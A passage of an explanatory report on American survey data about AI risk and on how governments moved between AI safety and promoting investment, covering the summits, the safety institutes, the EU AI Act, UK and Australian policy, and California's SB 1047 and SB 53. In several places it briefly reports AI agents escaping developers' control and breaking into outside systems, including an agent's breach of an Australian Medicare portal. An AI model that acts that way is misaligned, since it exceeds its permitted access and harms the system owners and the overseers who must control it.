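| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, according to the survey dates in Pew Research Center's full results (2026). In those eight months, many Americans tried ChatGPT for the first time, and the pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared. Concern then stayed level for three years, although campaigners sometimes describe growing alarm and some theories predict a decline.

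Overall concern has stayed level since 2023, but it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The group whose concern fell is large, but it is not the one that uses AI most. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT.

Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so people may answer with deepfakes or their own jobs in mind. The series therefore measures general unease well but is weak evidence about fear of a catastrophe.

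### More use, but narrow benefits

Use of AI grew quickly while concern held steady. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. Pew changed the question in between, so the exact increase is uncertain. But Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* shows a similar trend with a broader question. The share of adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% by summer 2026.

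Many of these people think the tools help them. In Pew's February survey, 30% of all adults said chatbots helped their productivity and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. They were gloomier about the next 20 years, especially for everyone else:

| Expected effect of AI over 20 years | Negative | Positive | Equally both | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society | 40% | 16% | 31% | 13% |
| On them personally | 31% | 23% | 27% | 19% |

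People may see AI's dangers as something that happens to others, which would fit the idea of psychological distance. Or they may be judging two different things accurately. A retired person, for example, has no job to lose but may still expect AI to put other people out of work. Adults under 30 were more negative than older adults on both questions, so the people with the most experience of chatbots don't seem to feel protected by that experience.

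People also expect AI's benefits mainly in medical research. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 13 areas of life, and medical research was the only one where more people expected AI to help than to harm (57% to 16%). Only 12% expected a good effect on jobs and 6% on privacy.

### Fear for human survival

The polls of September 2026 asked about catastrophe more directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In response, 73% said they were concerned, 38% very and 35% somewhat.

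The words "could potentially" make it easy to agree. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could reasonably be somewhat concerned, and so could someone who thinks AI will weaken humanity without ending it. Earlier in the year, pollsters who used stronger wording got much lower figures. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* reports that in March, 41% were concerned that a technology "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". That question covered every technology, including nuclear weapons, so if wording made no difference, it should have produced a higher figure than a question about AI alone.

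Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken in May and June for the magazine The Argument. In it, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction. Of the three figures, this is probably the best estimate of how many people expect that outcome. The 73% is better read as the share who feel uneasy about the possibility. Some of the difference may also reflect a real change in opinion, since Quinnipiac polled people just after a burst of news about rogue AI agents.

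In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. Quinnipiac found a similar preference. 47% of its respondents wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, which is notable support for what is roughly a conditional pause. Far more respondents (86%) favoured independent safety standards, even if these slowed development.

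Poll results on AI depend heavily on the answers people can choose from. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for Our World in Data, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. When Pew and Gallup offered a middle answer, many people chose it and only 9% were positive. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's daily lives, without a middle answer, 55% said more harm and 34% said more good.

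Roser included only surveys that recruited people at random, because opt-in panels, which anyone can join, can give badly biased results. That is a good reason to trust his overall conclusion more than any single figure from YouGov or Rutgers, which both use opt-in samples.

### Concern without urgency

Most Americans dislike where AI is going, but very few consider it the country's main problem. Each month Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the United States and sorts their answers into categories. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI, and the nearest one, the advancement of computers and technology, got 1% or less from spring to autumn 2026.

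An open question that asks people to name one problem misses their other concerns, and some worry about AI may be hidden in answers about jobs or the cost of living. Jain's poll let voters choose two issues, yet only 6% chose AI. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

The figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought AI would probably kill everyone and treated it as a leading issue. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these numbers very approximate, but expecting extinction seems to have had almost no effect on whether a voter gave AI priority.

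Some respondents may not have meant their answer literally. Others may think that no politician can do anything about the danger, or that it will come long after the next election. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move fast. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans until judges had overturned it. If he is right, low salience in 2026 is weak evidence of how salient the issue will be in 2028. The November exit poll, which covered AI and data centres, is a better guide to what moved votes that month.

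### Do people who use AI worry less?

People who use AI a lot are much more hopeful about its overall effect, but they share most of the other complaints. Annenberg asked 1,320 adults in June and July 2026 how often they had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it once or a few times, and heavy users many times or almost every day.

| View of AI | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
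|---|---|---|---|
| Its effect on the US over 10 years will be positive | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Its effect on the US over 10 years will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Its effect on jobs will be negative | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Its effect on privacy will be negative | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| The government has done too little to regulate it | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| They oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

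The first two rows fit the affect heuristic, under which people who like using AI should also judge it less harmful. The next two do not, because liking AI should also have improved people's expectations about jobs and privacy. Perhaps users answer the general question by thinking of their own experience and the specific ones by thinking of the news.

Part of the gap may exist because people who dislike AI avoid it. Age can't explain the gap, because Americans over 65 were the most likely not to use AI but the least negative about its effect on the country. Politics may explain a little of it. In a March 2026 poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026), 28% of very conservative people used AI regularly, compared with 18% of very liberal people.

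Two other surveys further weaken the case that using AI reassures people. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with 50% of all adults. In an older survey on possible causes of human extinction, YouGov found that frequent users were more likely to be concerned about AI ending humanity than people who never used it (63% against 37%). Frequent users at that time were probably enthusiasts who followed AI news and had heard the warnings, but the result shows that people can use AI often and still fear it more than non-users do.

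### Other countries

*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed than in the United States. Useful AI products are sold in most of those countries too, so their benefits can't have the same effect on opinion everywhere. The job market, news coverage of AI and trust in government could all matter.

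Some version of the claim that concern fades as AI use grows could still be true elsewhere. It would gain support if concern fell fastest in the countries where AI use grew fastest, but showing that would take several rounds of the same survey. Comparing countries at one point in time isn't enough, because the optimistic ones may have been optimistic before chatbots existed.

### Why AI took so long to divide the parties

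Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned about AI in Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, but that the parties were level by 2025. In June 2026, 56% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 49% of Republicans.

Fear of catastrophe has moved in the same direction. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who worry about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap between parties, with 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans calling the risks very serious.

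The change of president is the most likely cause. Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down, and partisans often judge a policy by who is responsible for it. In Pew's surveys, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in 2026, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. However, a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that about 85% of each party considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. Rutgers also found that majorities of both parties favoured strict regulation.

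*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* reports an experiment that may explain why politicians left the subject alone for so long. The experiment surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. In the control group, which read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI or automation, so there was substantial public demand for political action.

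The researchers randomly assigned everyone else to read one of three statements by an invented politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, while in the pessimistic one the politician warned of job losses and promised to protect workers. The balanced statement combined the two. Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign a petition on Change.org.

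| Statement | Change in demand for intervention | Change in willingness to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |

The messages mostly moved people away from the views they already held. Pessimists who read the optimistic statement became less worried about job losses, and optimists who read the pessimistic one became more worried. Politicians who want to mobilize their own supporters gain little from an issue like this, and uncertainty about who will gain or lose from AI gives them another reason to wait.

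The pessimistic statement didn't make participants less willing to act, which is more encouraging for campaigners than the paper's title suggests, but it didn't make them more willing either. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did, though the link came at the end of the survey, when some had probably lost interest. When the researchers questioned 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

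All this happened before Trump's second term and before Democrats and Republicans switched positions. The experiment explains quite well why there was little partisan conflict over AI in 2024, but it can't show that AI will stay out of party politics.

### What made people more worried

Data centres can hardly explain a jump in concern that had already happened by August 2023. ChatGPT and the warnings that followed it fit the dates much better, but they came so close together that Pew's series can't separate their effects.

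Reports that AI agents had escaped their developers' control multiplied in late summer 2026, too late to affect Pew's June survey. Quinnipiac's polls suggest that the reports didn't make people more pessimistic about AI in general. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. That share had risen 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026).

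Opinion on the pace of AI followed a similar pattern. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. An autumn poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, put the figure at 64% (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Pew let people say they weren't sure, so its figure is, if anything, the stronger of the two. The incidents may still have raised fear of extinction in particular, which Quinnipiac's question about daily life would miss. YouGov did report in mid-September that concern was rising quickly.

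Fear for jobs has kept growing. In a survey by Gallup (2026), 79% expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over 10 years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 62% to 75%, which matches the rise in their general concern. People aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect job losses, from 69% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, yet they became less concerned about AI overall. Job fears probably matter most to people who have most of their working lives ahead of them.

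**Data centres.** Opposition to data centres rose faster than any other attitude covered here, but pessimism about AI did not rise with it. Annenberg surveyed people in late winter and summer 2026, interviewing 1,241 of them both times. Across the two full samples, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61%, while the share who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a difference that could be chance. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that opponents mostly cited electricity costs, water use and noise, concerns that could apply to any large factory.

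Warnings from the industry are hard to assess because the public distrusts the people who give them. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People might still believe a warning that seems to go against the speaker's interests, and they also hear these warnings through journalists and campaigners.

A small survey at Harvard University gives some idea of how a direct warning can affect people's views on AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke there for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from the moderator, Greg Kestin, and from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after the event when asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or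 similarly severe disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the audience raised their estimate, 7% lowered it and the rest kept theirs the same. The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed most, with nine raising their estimate and none lowering it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

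This is thin evidence about the wider public. People who go to an evening talk on a book with that title are already interested, and the audience began with a median estimate of about 50%, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% to a similar question in 2023. There was no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and an author of the paper, and people answered before leaving the room. The most useful result is the difference between newcomers and experts. If it holds more widely, warnings will have the most effect the first time people hear them, which would fit a jump in 2023 followed by a plateau.

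### Which explanations for fading survive

General concern about AI did not fall in the United States as AI became more useful to far more people, contrary to the simplest prediction. This doesn't refute the affect heuristic, which describes how individuals judge a technology, and heavy users do view AI more positively. Growing use may have reassured some people while bad news alarmed others, leaving overall concern flat. Annenberg could test this with its existing data by checking whether people who started using AI between its two surveys became more hopeful than those who still didn't use it. It would have to add a question on extinction to learn about fear of catastrophe.

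The issue-attention cycle could still apply to AI, which has barely entered it. Only 1% of people name AI as an issue, so attention has not reached a peak from which it could fall. The long plateau in Pew's series fits what happened with the environment, where support for protection outlasted the excitement. The test will be whether the worries of September 2026 persist a year later in answers to exactly the same questions.

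There is little sign of a "finite pool of worry", in which concern about one problem reduces concern about others. Fear for jobs and opposition to data centres both grew without general concern falling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an Associated Press and NORC poll in which about eight in ten Americans wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to give priority to protecting workers. A proper test would also track worry about unrelated crises, several times a year.

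Discounting and psychological distance will remain almost untested as explanations until pollsters ask when people expect the danger to arrive and what they would give up for safety. Voters gave AI low priority even when they thought extinction was likely. Steep discounting would produce this result, but so would helplessness.

The polls best fit the explanation that organised interests keep AI laws weak. Large majorities want stricter rules, as do 63% of the heaviest users, so the public's enjoyment of AI is a poor explanation for weak laws. But the same gap between opinion and law could arise without any lobbying if voters care more about other issues, because politicians would then have little to fear from ignoring their views on AI. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare AI bills that faced similar public opinion but very different amounts of industry spending.

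## How governments moved between safety and opportunity

Governments' interest in AI safety has been much less steady than public concern. Americans were about as worried about AI in June 2026 as in August 2023. Between those dates, several governments went from warning of catastrophe to promoting investment, and some then moved partway back toward safety after AI agents broke into outside systems. This pattern closely resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle. Boredom is one possible cause. Another is that governments changed hands, and new ministers had their own reasons to want AI companies as partners.

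### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

According to TIME (2026), the global AI summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. There have been four so far:

| Summit | Main emphasis | What participants signed | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Risks from frontier AI | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None of those attending |
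| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Two statements by governments, and safety commitments by 16 companies | China did not sign the governments' statements |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Investment, jobs and AI in the public interest | A statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI by about 60 countries, including China | The US and Britain |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits | A declaration by 89 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None among the G7 |

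The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) repeats the AI safety movement's worries almost unchanged. It names "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk and warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". But the signatories promised little beyond studying the risks and meeting again, and they also endorsed a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

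The practical results were better than the text. Ministers told the UK Parliament that these included the world's first AI Safety Institute, a scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio, and safety policies they had encouraged companies to publish.

In Seoul, companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu agreed to define which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This was the strongest promise of the series, but nobody had the power to enforce it. PauseAI UK (2026) later coordinated a cross-party letter in which more than 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments. The pledge that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was also unenforceable.

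France wanted its summit to be about action, and President Macron used it to announce €109 billion of AI investment. The American vice president, JD Vance, said there that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain gave different reasons for not signing the summit's statement, which it said was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Many critics assumed Britain was simply following Washington. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

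A year later, the Indian hosts built their declaration around the idea that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that it contained no concrete commitments, only voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity. At first 86 countries endorsed it, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the later count of 89. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomes a "decisive shift from focusing on theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits.

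The summits probably make the change in governments' views look larger than it was, because each host set its own agenda. Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, points out that India's summit was the first of the series in the Global South. India had always had more to gain from cheap AI in clinics and schools than from a debate about a few American laboratories. The United States is better evidence of a real change, since it signed a warning of catastrophic harm in 2023 but, under a new president, refused to sign a much milder text in 2025.

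### New names for the safety institutes

Three days after the Paris summit closed, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK Government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* cited national security, crime and economic growth as the reasons. Ministers expected the institute to raise public confidence in AI, so that more people would use it and the economy would grow. They announced a partnership with Anthropic on the same day, partly to improve public services.

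Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". The institute gained a team to study criminal misuse of AI, including its use to make images of child sexual abuse, and closer ties with the defence ministry's scientists. But it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Critics doubted that so little had changed. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, described the change as a turn towards defence. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* (2025) repeats an observation that the government's Plan for Change never used the words "harm", "safety" or "threat". That omission indicates what ministers wanted to talk about, but it is poor evidence of what the institute's scientists were doing. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle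 told MPs that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, according to the record on Parallel Parliament (2025). Loss of control therefore stayed within the institute's remit. AI ethics researchers had the most reason to complain, because bias was the subject the institute ruled out.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complains that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The centre would still test models, under voluntary agreements with companies, but would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. Loss of control was not among the examples. The centre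 also took on several jobs that had more to do with rivalry between countries:

- comparing American AI with that of adversaries, and looking for back doors in the adversaries' systems;
- opposing "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology;
- making sure the United States dominated international AI standards.

American commentators disagreed about how much the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute mattered. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities, Not Semantics*, sees a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, was relieved that the core mission had survived. Both views have some merit. The government kept its ability to test models, which would have been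 slow to rebuild, but it also asked the testers to defend the industry abroad, which could make it awkward for them to publish bad results about an American model.

### What Europe kept and what it delayed

The European Union went furthest in turning concern into law. Under its AI Act, adopted in 2024, developers of general-purpose models must document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Their developers must:

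- notify the European Commission;
- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce any systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and hacking.

These duties began in August 2025, and from August 2026 the act lets the Commission fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply and lists loss of control among the risks to assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

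By then European officials were worried about falling behind the United States and China. During the week of the Paris summit, the Commission dropped a planned directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to claim compensation. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes as the first formal set of amendments to the act. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before much of the original law was due to apply.

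That part covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, mark exams or decide who gets a loan. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, stand-alone systems have until 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months, and systems built into products have until 2 August 2028, a delay of a year.

The Commission had a practical reason for delay as well as an economic one. Companies can show that they meet the high-risk rules by following technical standards, and PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026) quotes the Commission blaming "the delayed preparation of standards". The Commission first proposed that the countdown to the rules begin only once standards and other tools were ready. A joint committee of the European Parliament rejected this by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, because it left companies without a date to plan for. Most of these legislators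 evidently wanted to postpone the rules rather than lose them.

The AI amendments don't seem to justify digital rights groups' description of the wider package as the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, says the act still matches rules to risk. The EU also banned apps that make fake nude images and gave the Commission's AI Office more power over some systems built on general-purpose models, according to the press release in 1848's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*. But the missing standards don't explain why the Commission also dropped the liability directive. Competitiveness was probably a major reason for both.

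The delays mostly affect rules on present harms and leave frontier developers' duties unchanged. This is surprising if politicians find distant dangers the easiest to neglect. Cost is a likely explanation, because only a few companies, most of them American, build frontier models, whereas thousands of European businesses might use a high-risk system. AI ethics researchers could cite this pattern as support for the distraction hypothesis, but officials justified the delays by citing late standards and burdens on business, not a need to focus on catastrophic risks.

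### The turn back towards safety

In late summer and autumn 2026, companies and researchers disclosed that AI agents had attacked or tried to attack government websites in Australia, the United States and Canada. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes how these reports and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put pressure on the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham. Burnham promised to put AI "centre stage" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

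His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was at first reluctant to legislate. He told an audience at the Labour Party conference that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. He saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer quoted by Breese thought Narayan was overstating the legal position, since a developer who copies material without permission risks being sued but is not forbidden to train a model.

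The government had moved towards safety by 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and considering how to cover "loss of control risks" in a cyber security bill already in the House of Lords. In a speech that day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectors of 1833. He said earlier laws to protect children in factories had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. This is a good argument for funding inspectors, but unlike the inspectors of 1833, the institute has no law to enforce.

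A week later the government proposed an amendment to the bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it would help officials find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that later regulations would set the details. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks the amendment goes much further. She believes it would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world and require them to test their models if an energy company or data centre in Britain relied on those models. She fears that developers would then keep their best systems out of Britain, which depends on foreign AI.

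Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The figures support her less than she suggests. Britain had no frontier AI law, so such a law can't have caused its delays, and the gap between Britain and the EU is only four percentage points. But some businesses share her concern. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks who warns against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness" but also asks for closer monitoring of what AI agents do.

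In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced mandatory national AI standards, with legislation to follow in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. But he also warned that an attempt to legislate for every risk could mean "Australia missing out on investment altogether", according to Capital Brief's *Mandatory AI standards to hit parliament next year*.

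In September OpenAI told the government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June. On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator that could fine frontier AI companies. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists the duties it would enforce, including letting independent evaluators test models, publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents quickly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) says companies would have to report "misaligned behavior", meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions.

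Albanese announced mandatory standards for Australia two months before his government knew about the breach, so the breach can't explain that decision. But it probably changed what the standards were for, because the July plans gave a lot of attention to data centres and artists' copyright, while the November plans concentrated on frontier models. The government also argued that safety rules would attract investment by building trust, which reverses the usual argument about competitiveness. Nobody has tested that claim yet. The penalties and the date of the bill are still unknown.

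### What expert advocacy achieved

Expert advocates did well on the first of the four tests of influence, being consulted. Sunak's government listened to them before it founded its institute, and Australian advocates had campaigned for one since 2023. When the Australian government agreed in November 2025, Australians for AI Safety called it "a great start" in *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). The announcement came seven months before the Medicare breach, so it is one of the clearer cases of a government doing what advocates had asked without being prompted by an accident at home.

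Advocates also passed the second test by setting the agenda at Bletchley Park, but their success did not last through the next two years of summits. Safety returned to the agenda in 2026 mainly because AI agents misbehaved, but officials described the problem in the movement's terms, such as "loss of control" and "misaligned". Some policy proposals were also ready. Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* summarises one by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, which had warned that the government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. This supports Whittlestone's view that advocates can usefully prepare while governments are focused on other issues.

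The EU's AI Act is the only law described here that already binds frontier developers. Safety advocates pressed for its rules on the most powerful models, but ChatGPT's arrival during the negotiations would have forced legislators to deal with such models anyway. Before it won the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful AI. More than two years later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. They listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment.

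The law would pass the fourth test, effective enforcement, only if the Commission used its new powers and a company changed what it does. British testing may already have led developers to fix faults in their models, but they take part voluntarily. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before the British institute saw them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". Washington had dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and the institute went on to test Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

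Whether a safety measure survived a change of government depended largely on whether it was a law, an agency or a declaration. The EU's frontier duties outlasted the election of a more business-minded European Parliament in 2024. The British institute kept its main work under a Conservative government and two Labour prime ministers, and even the American institute kept testing models. The warnings that governments signed at Bletchley Park had much less effect on their successors. Downs expected agencies to outlive the attention that created them, and so far they have. But an agency that relies on goodwill can lose access to models within days, which is why the committee wants Parliament to give the British institute a legal right to test them. Even then, an American developer could respond by not releasing its model in Britain.

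## What advocates won and lost in American law

Congress has never passed a safety law that binds frontier AI developers. At the end of 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI legislative tracker* (2025) listed one enacted statute, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. The AI safety movement has done better in California and New York. It has also helped stop Congress from preempting, or overriding, state laws.

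### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or cyberattacks that do $500 million of damage. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and let the state's attorney general sue them.

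SB 1047's three main sponsors were the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode), and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that Hinton and Bengio backed it. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Elon Musk, whose AI company would have had to comply. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

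OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation".

Wiener had already made concessions. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a version of the bill that set up a new state body to oversee the developers. Engadget reports that a later draft assigned oversight to a nine-member board inside an existing agency. The encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate.

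Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill:

- singled out large, expensive models, although smaller ones might turn out to be just as dangerous;
- ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data;
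- did not rest on enough evidence about how AI was developing.

These can't be his only reasons. A year later he signed a bill that had the same 10²⁶ threshold, also didn't account for how people use a model, and also put its heaviest duties only on the largest companies. Only his third objection had been answered by then, in a report from experts he had appointed. The replacement was also much cheaper for the companies, which probably mattered at least as much.

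Newsom's veto of SB 1047 was a defeat for a fairly united movement. Its main organisations and best-known scientists had all wanted the bill, and both houses had passed it comfortably. But Newsom also wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he announced the expert effort on the day of the veto.

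### What SB 53 gave up

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, was one of the three experts who led the governor's working group. The group recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on those recommendations, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

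| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Harms covered | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage from certain causes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
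| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but the company must publish summaries of its risk assessments |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to halt training and every copy it controls | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | No requirement, but the framework must describe any use of outside assessors |
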